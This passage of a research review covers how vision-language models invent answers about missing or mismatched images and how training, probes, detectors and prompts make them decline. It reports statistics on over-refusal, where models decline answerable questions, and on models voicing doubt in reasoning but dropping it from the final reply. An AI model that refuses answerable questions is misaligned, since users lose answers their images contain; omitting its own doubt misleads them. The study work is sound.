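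Other models varied as much. Gemma-3-12B declined 5.2% of the valid questions with one seed and 22.3% with another, and InternVL3-8B declined 6.2% and 44.3%. That last run had the lowest mirage rate of the 15, 2.9%, but its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. The researchers trained most of the other models only once, so those models' low false abstention rates may partly be luck.

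A false abstention can replace a wrong answer as well as a right one. In the table of training examples, the model trained on all four kinds of image declined 22.2% of the valid questions and answered 51.8% correctly. The model trained on valid images alone declined none and answered 56.2% correctly, and the one trained on valid and blank images answered 59.0% correctly. On balance, between a fifth and a third of the first model's refusals replaced a right answer, and the rest replaced a wrong one. If wrong answers are harmful, these refusals are a smaller loss than if they had all replaced right answers, but they still leave users without answers that their images contain.

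### Adjusting the threshold after training

Without retraining the model, a developer can change how readily it declines to answer. The model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every possible token and chooses the one with the highest score. Both refusals begin with the same token, so adding a number b to that token's score at the start of the reply makes refusals more likely if b is positive and less likely if b is negative.

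For seed 2, Ahmed and colleagues found that setting b to about −1.79 reduced false abstention to 10%. Since e^1.79 is about 6, the model then declines only if it gives the first token of a refusal at least six times the probability of any other first token. The next table gives the development-set results when they set b to keep false abstention below various limits.

| Limit on false abstention | Seed 2: mirages | Seed 2: accuracy | Seed 0: mirages | Seed 0: accuracy |
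|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment (29.2% and 5.6%) | 6.0% | 45.4% | 14.1% | 53.0% |
| 5% | 12.1% | 55.4% | 14.9% | 53.0% |
| 10% | 10.3% | 54.0% | 11.9% | 51.6% |
| 20% | 7.7% | 50.0% | 8.6% | 46.0% |
| 30% | 5.8% | 45.2% | 6.2% | 41.0% |

The mirage rates of the two seeds differ by 8 percentage points without the adjustment and by less than 3 at the same limit, so most of the difference comes from how readily the models decline to answer.

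When wrong images are rare, the adjustment avoids many false abstentions and lets through only a few more mirages. Suppose again that 2% of 1,000 requests have a blank or wrong image. On the development set's figures, seed 2 without adjustment prevents about 7.7 mirages but adds 270 false abstentions. With the 5% limit, it prevents about 6.5 mirages and adds at most 33 false abstentions.

The researchers chose these values of b on the same questions they used to measure the results. When they chose b on one half of the questions and tested it on the other, aiming for 10% false abstention, the false abstention rate was 11.4% and the mirage rate was 10.5%. The adjustment also doesn't fix the hardest cases, wrong images from the same domain, where the mirage rate at the 10% limit was 27.0% for seed 2 and 31.4% for seed 0. The developer also needs access to the model's token scores, or an interface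 that can alter them.

### Detectors and prompts as alternatives

A developer who can't retrain a model can put a detector in front of it. Ahmed and colleagues tested eight published methods on the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One of the best used SigLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image matches text. If the image and question match poorly, the program declines before the main model answers. Another was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the main model's internal state before it starts to write. ReFrain, the method in *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026), also addresses the gap between what a model represents internally and what it does.

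| Method | Mirages | False abstention | Accuracy on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| TIDE, both stages (seed 2) | 6.0% | 29.2% | 45.4% |
| TIDE, decline stage only (seed 2) | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| SigLIP detector | 6.0% | 25.8% | 38.4% |
| Probe of the internal state | 5.4% | 38.2% | 40.2% |
| Prompt that tells the model to abstain when unsure | 7.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% |
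| Prompt that first asks whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% | 24.2% |

On this model, the best detectors prevented as many mirages as TIDE. Training led to higher accuracy on valid images than the detectors did, because a detector can only discard answers, while training can also improve them. Both prompts caused more false abstentions than TIDE, and the second prompt made the model decline most of the questions it should have answered.

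Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the lowest mirage rate of the ten models before training. This favours the detectors, because when a detector wrongly accepts an image, the untrained model answers and may invent what it describes. The researchers therefore repeated the SigLIP comparison on the other models, setting SigLIP's threshold to match TIDE's false abstention rate. This was possible for 13 of the 15 runs. TIDE had the lower mirage rate in nine of those runs and SigLIP in one. In the other three, the rates were too close to tell which was lower.

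They also adapted the code from *Mirage Probes* as a detector. When scored by the judge that saw only the replies, this detector left a mirage rate of 13.1%, about twice the 6.4% for the decline stage, and caused more false abstentions. The comparison doesn't include *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a detector by several of the same researchers that combines a check for blank images, a measure of how well the image fits the question, and the model's own assessment.

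Combining SigLIP with TIDE didn't help much. On seed 2, it lowered the mirage rate from 6.0% to 3.9% but raised false abstention from 29.2% to 43.8%. Both methods are weakest on wrong images from the same domain, so one seldom corrects the other's mistakes.

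## Models that register the gap and answer anyway

In the TIDE comparison, a probe of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal state could flag most mirages before the model began to write, but it also raised many false alarms. The model therefore had some information that the image didn't fit the question, and it answered anyway. In several studies from 2026, researchers measure this kind of information directly and try to make models act on it.

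### How a linear probe works

A vision-language model processes its input in layers. Each layer represents the image and the question as long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from one of these lists. If h is the list, the probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. To build a probe for unanswerable questions, researchers run the model on questions with known labels, record the activations, and choose w and b so that p is high for the unanswerable ones. The model itself doesn't change.

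A common measure of a probe is its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unanswerable question a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

### Physics videos with an unknowable outcome

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) contains 1,404 pairs of test items made with a physics simulator. In each pair, the video settles the answer to one item, while the other item differs by one change that makes the answer unknowable.

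| What changes | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A wall hides the outcome | 202 |
| The video stops before a chaotic process ends, such as while dice are still tumbling | 500 |
| The question asks for a detail that even the full video can't show | 202 |
| The question has a false premise, such as a ball colour that doesn't appear | 500 |

In half of the pairs, then, only the question changes. The test's score is

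accuracy on answerable items × (share of unanswerable items declined − share of answerable items declined),

or zero if the bracket is negative. A model that answers 70% of the answerable items correctly, declines 5% of them and declines 40% of the unanswerable ones scores 0.7 × (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.245. Always answering and always declining both score zero. The score multiplies separate averages, so it doesn't measure how often a model handles both items in a pair correctly.

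The ordinary prompt told the model that its output would guide a robot and asked for a final answer. A second version added an instruction to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient. The table shows how that instruction changed the results for five of the 16 models.

| Model | Unanswerable items declined | Answerable items declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% → 78% | 1.5% → 4.3% | 0.292 → 0.467 |
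| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% → 83% | 1.5% → 4.2% | 0.199 → 0.564 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 10% → 57% | 0.6% → 1.4% | 0.064 → 0.400 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% → 39% | 1.1% → 8.9% | 0.142 → 0.155 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% → 76% | 2.8% → 25.6% | 0.160 → 0.215 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score under the ordinary prompt. The instruction helped the large models much more than the small ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the answerable items stayed at 72%, which suggests that its extra false abstentions mostly replaced wrong answers. Gemma, one of the small models, declined a quarter of the answerable items. Part of the improvement may come from relaxing the ordinary prompt's demand for a final answer.

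Pramono and colleagues also examined about 100 invented answers from each of six models. Between 87% and 99% of these answers described things that the video didn't show. The models that reasoned at length expressed doubt in 17% to 24% of these cases and then left it out of the final reply. Qwen3-VL's reasoning version expressed doubt most often, but it declined only 71.7% of the false-premise questions, while the version without reasoning declined 82.3%. Reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more likely to abstain, so the effect depends on the model.

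The paper reports that models detect an impossible question about four times as readily as missing visual evidence. That ratio is uncertain because it comes from an original evaluation whose results differ from the main ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer for 24.5% of the unfinished chaotic videos in one set of results and 42.7% in the other.

### What the probes recovered

A probe could separate the two items in a pair just by detecting a wall, so Pramono and colleagues trained each probe on one kind of change and tested it on another. Across 12 such combinations on Qwen3-VL-8B, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91, with a median of about 0.83. A probe trained on hidden outcomes scored 0.76 on unfinished videos, and one trained on unfinished videos scored 0.88 on hidden outcomes.

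These two figures were almost the same, at 0.76 and 0.87, when the researchers kept only the unanswerable videos that the model had confidently answered, along with their answerable twins. The signal was therefore present even when the model failed to abstain. The figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test results to choose the best of 37 layers for each combination. Two other open models gave broadly similar results, with some combinations close to chance and others close to perfect.

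### Photographs that don't give the answer away

*From Knowing to Abstaining* uses ordinary, unedited photographs. Its dataset, VAD-R, addresses the weakness that spoiled training on AbstainEQA, where the wording of a question revealed that it had no answer. A model wrote 30,386 candidate questions about photographs that people had described in detail. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from the text alone whether a question was answerable, and discarded the questions for which it could. A second model checked the remaining 4,066 unanswerable questions against the photographs and kept 926. Adding an equal number of answerable questions brought the set to 1,852, of which 300 are for testing. In a manual check of 100 test questions, 93 had correct annotations.

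As a further check, the researchers trained text-only classifiers on several benchmarks. The classifiers were right 48% of the time on VAD-R, no better than guessing, but 90% of the time on Miyai and colleagues' multiple-choice benchmark.

They then tested 11 models in two ways. In one, they gave the model only the photograph and the question. In the other, they asked the model whether the question was answerable, yes or no.

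| | Unanswerable questions recognised | Answerable questions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Eight open models, answering directly | 11.4% | 0.0% |
| Eight open models, asked to judge | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Three closed models, answering directly | 16.3% | 2.0% |
| Three closed models, asked to judge | 94.9% | 31.6% |

Asking for a judgement also led the models to reject many answerable questions, so part of the gap comes from their rejecting more questions overall. But the share of correct decisions also rose, from 55.7% to 77.6% for the open models and from 57.2% to 81.7% for the closed ones. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, similar activations separated answerable from unanswerable questions whether the model was judging or answering. A direction found while the model was judging separated the questions almost as well while it was answering, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.92.

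### Training a model to act on the signal

The paper's method, Rep2Act, trains the model to write one token, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, before its reasoning and answer. A small classifier also uses the model's activations to estimate the probability that the question is answerable. The system averages this estimate with the model's own probability for A, writes A if the average is at least 50% and U otherwise, and lets the model continue from that token.

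One part of the training widens the gap between the scores for A and U. Models sometimes wrote U and then answered anyway, so another part makes the correct reply more likely after the correct token than after the wrong one. On the VAD-R test questions, the share of correct decisions about whether to answer rose from 56.7% to 86.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 59.3% to 88.7% for the 7B version. Without those two parts, the smaller model reached 73.0%. Training meant to align the internal signal, without acting directly on the choice between A and U, added less than one percentage point.

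A model can decline for the wrong reason, for example by citing blur when a thumb covers the date. VAD-R therefore also measures content accuracy, which requires a correct answer to each answerable question and a valid explanation of what is missing from each unanswerable one. This matters as much as the decision to answer or decline, because a user told to fix the wrong problem may take another useless photograph. An earlier method, LVLM-LP, uses a probe to decide when to decline, starts the refusal with a fixed phrase, and lets the unchanged model finish the sentence. With the 3B model, it chose correctly between answering and declining 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its replies had correct content, compared with 30.0% for the original model. The paper reports that Rep2Act also improves content accuracy.

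The gains hardly carried over to other benchmarks. On TUBench, the 3B model's correct decisions rose from 53.3% to 56.8%, and on UNK-VQA from 50.6% to 55.4%. Accuracy on three ordinary image benchmarks changed by less than one point, so the training did little harm there. A developer would probably need to train on examples from the intended use.

### Mirages when an image is present

*Mirage Probes* tests whether a model's activations reveal a mirage-like answer when the model does receive the image. The researchers rephrased each question four times and compared the model's replies with and without the image. They labelled a reply mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and not mirage-like if it instead objected that the image was missing. They then paired replies that had opposite labels but answered nearly identical questions about the same image.

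On radiology questions, linear probes classified 75% of replies correctly for Ovis2.5-2B and 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B. On the university-level questions of MMMU-Pro, they classified 65% and 58% correctly. Probes given the difference between two matched replies reached 96% to 97% on the radiology questions, but a deployed assistant has no matched reply to compare.

The paper suggests that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it forms a false internal picture, and removing clues from the questions would not prevent that. The hypothesis is based on differences between benchmarks, and the researchers leave experiments that could test the causes of mirages to future work.

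### Why a readable signal may go unused

Suppose two of a model's activations, h₁ and h₂, are both 1 when a thumb covers the date on a carton and 0 when it doesn't. The later layers use only h₂. A probe that reads only h₁ can always tell whether the date is covered, but setting h₁ to 0 would not change the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes unused information like that in h₁ as possibly left over from earlier processing.

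*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method. The remedy is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this by removing properties such as parts of speech from a text model's activations. They found that how well a probe could read a property didn't indicate how much the model's word predictions depended on it.

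Vision models show the same mismatch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied models that count objects. Probes could read the count from the object patches in the final layer, but those patches had no causal influence on the output. Patches in the middle layers did influence the output, although probes read the count from them poorly.

A probe can also mix signals the model uses with signals it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe used with those that affected the model's output. Removing the features common to both flipped the output far more often than removing the probe's other features. How researchers fit the probe matters too. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes without a penalty on large weights read the target well, but interventions along their directions failed. Choosing the penalty by how well the interventions worked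 largely fixed this.

### What intervention experiments add

Pramono and colleagues averaged a model's activations over unanswerable items and subtracted the average over answerable ones. They treated the difference as a direction, which they then added or subtracted while the model worked on a different kind of item.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, with the prompt that allowed "I don't know", adding the direction raised abstention on answerable items from 11% to 54%. Subtracting it lowered abstention on unanswerable items from 67% to 32%. Under the ordinary prompt, adding the direction raised abstention only from 0% to 1%. The prompt seems to control whether the signal can affect the reply, but only in some models. In LLaVA-Video-7B, adding the direction raised abstention from 13% to 50% even under the ordinary prompt.

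These experiments show that the direction can affect abstention. But both changes made the model's decisions worse, so the experiments don't show that adding the direction to every question would help. The paper concludes that the bottleneck is expression, not perception. The results partly support this, but a model that acted on a signal that separates the items imperfectly would still abstain on some answerable questions.

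Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, compared instructions, training and activation changes on 900 unanswerable questions about 176 images. They built the activation direction from unanswerable questions, some that the model had declined and some that it had answered, so the direction reflects the model's tendency to refuse more than a difference in evidence. The table gives refusal rates, with the last column calculated from the published changes.

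| Model | Unchanged | Told to refuse if evidence is insufficient | After supervised training | Activations changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 87.7% | 21.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 90.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 94.9% | 39.9% |

Moving the instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in the two InternVL models and raised them by 15 in Qwen. An instruction to refuse only harmful requests, which didn't apply to these questions, had a much smaller effect overall.

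Training increased refusals the most, but depending on the method, up to a third of the trained models' replies both refused and tried to answer. A program that searches for "I can't tell" would count such a reply as an abstention even if the reply also included a made-up date.

The activation change had a smaller effect, raising refusals by 1 to 15 points across seven prompt conditions. In the two conditions with controls, it raised them by 5 to 12 points more than a random direction or one built from shuffled labels, so the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model. None of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe an image, but almost any image supports a description, so this result is weak evidence about false abstention on harder questions. Suresh and colleagues caution that the unmodified model may not use this direction to judge whether a question is answerable.

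One direction may not suit every kind of gap. *Dr. No* changes a few internal features associated with answering or abstaining, more strongly when the abstention features are already active. On LLaVA-1.6, it worked best when either the image or the answer options didn't match the question. It was less effective when the options were plausible but the correct one was missing.

### Vetoing answers within a budget

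A system can also use the signal without changing the model. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) presents ReFrain, a separate method from Rep2Act. The developer sets a limit on how many correct answers they are willing to lose, and ReFrain declines as many unanswerable questions as it can within that limit.

ReFrain works on multiple-choice questions that include "none of the above", which counts as abstaining. It has three steps:

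1. A linear probe turns the model's scores for every possible first token into one number, which is lower when the question looks unanswerable.
2. On separate calibration images, the system sets the highest threshold that keeps the number of lost correct answers within the budget.
3. If a new question falls below the threshold, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above". Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged.

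Suppose the model answers five calibration questions correctly, and the probe gives them scores of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 1. If the developer allows no losses, the threshold can be at most 1. If the developer allows one loss, the threshold can rise to 4, and the system can veto more of the unanswerable questions. The developer can change the budget without retraining.

The system can only veto answers, so it never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, but it also can't correct mistakes. With a budget of zero and 183 groups of calibration images, the chance of losing any correct answer in a new group is at most 1 in 184. Like the robots' conformal guarantee, this bound holds only if the new images come from the same source as the calibration images. It doesn't cover budgets above zero.

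Zhang compared ReFrain with CLIP-UP and ordinary refusal training, starting each from the same Qwen2.5-VL-3B model, which had already learned to answer the benchmark's questions. CLIP-UP (Vardi, Nir and Shamir, 2025) uses a separate model to measure how well the image matches the question combined with each option, then feeds the result to the vision-language model as an extra input. The version in this comparison also trains a small set of added weights. The test had 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable items.

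| Method | Unanswerable items declined | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.63% | – | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed in calibration | 61.94% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 74.05% | 8 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP | 64.65% | 62 | 41 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 87.47% | 140 | 33 |
| ReFrain's probe at its default threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 |

Calibration provides most of the protection, since the same probe lost 298 correct answers at its default threshold and 8 at the calibrated one. The quality of the signal also matters. With a classifier based on CLIP-UP's image-matching features, the system also lost 8 correct answers after calibration, but it declined only 56.59% of the unanswerable items. Losses on new questions can exceed the budget. With a 1% budget, ReFrain lost 70 correct answers, or 1.24%.

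The choice between ReFrain and refusal training depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If they make up 2% of 1,000 requests, then at these rates ReFrain with the 0.5% budget prevents about 4 wrong answers and loses 1 correct one. Refusal training prevents about 7 wrong answers, loses 24 correct ones and corrects 6 wrong ones. If preventing a wrong answer matters as much as keeping a correct one, refusal training becomes the better choice when more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable.

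The benchmark also includes questions whose flaw has nothing to do with the image.

| What makes the question unanswerable | ReFrain, 0.5% budget | CLIP-UP | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right option is missing | 60.5% | 38.8% | 80.4% |
| The options don't fit the question | 85.4% | 77.4% | 94.1% |
| The image doesn't fit the question | 68.4% | 76.8% | 82.7% |

ReFrain's advantage over CLIP-UP comes from questions with faulty answer options. When the image was wrong, the case closest to a photograph of the wrong carton, CLIP-UP declined more often. The same happened in a final test on science diagrams, where ReFrain declined 33.7% of the questions with wrong images and CLIP-UP declined 42.4%. Across all question types in that test, ReFrain declined 66.1% of the unanswerable items and lost none of its 836 correct answers. With refusal training, the model declined 71.0%, lost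 4 correct answers and corrected 5 wrong ones, so the training did much less harm there.

The main comparison used one 3-billion-parameter model and one training run. An assistant that answers in its own words has no "none of the above" option to substitute for a vetoed answer. A developer could use a fixed sentence instead, but it would not tell the user what is missing or how to retake the photograph.

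### When a prompt is enough

Plain prompting needs no training data, probe or access to the model's activations. Wang and Nalisnick (2026) found in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* that such prompting brought models close to perfect reliability in several tests on natural images. Their earlier preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), gives the details.

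In one test, models had to sort photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and cars, and the prompt let them reject any that fitted none. In another, they had to classify heart tracings (ECGs) as normal or abnormal and reject images of random lines. The false abstention rates below were calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Out-of-category photographs rejected | Valid photographs rejected | Random lines rejected | Valid ECGs rejected |
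|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.6% | 1.6% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.4% | 2.4% | 100% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.7% | 1.2% | 97.2% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 71.8% | 0.4% | 30.8% | 7% |

GPT-4o-mini rejected every image of random lines, but it also rejected nearly nine in ten real ECGs.

Allowing the models to reply "unknown" to noisy photographs made their remaining answers much more accurate, and they rejected more photographs as the noise increased. On galaxy images, accuracy fell as human volunteers disagreed more about the galaxy's shape, but allowing the models to abstain barely helped. Wang and Nalisnick think the models lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise which galaxies were ambiguous. A prompt that allows abstention helps only when the model can already recognise which images are unclear.

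They also propose a way to predict, without labelled images, whether prompting will work. The model writes 20 captions for the same image, and a program measures how much their meanings differ. For natural photographs, the captions varied more as the noise increased, and the photographs that models rejected had more varied captions. For galaxies, the variation did not increase as the volunteers disagreed more. A developer could run this check on clear and damaged images from the intended use. If the captions for the damaged images are no more varied, an instruction to abstain probably won't be enough.
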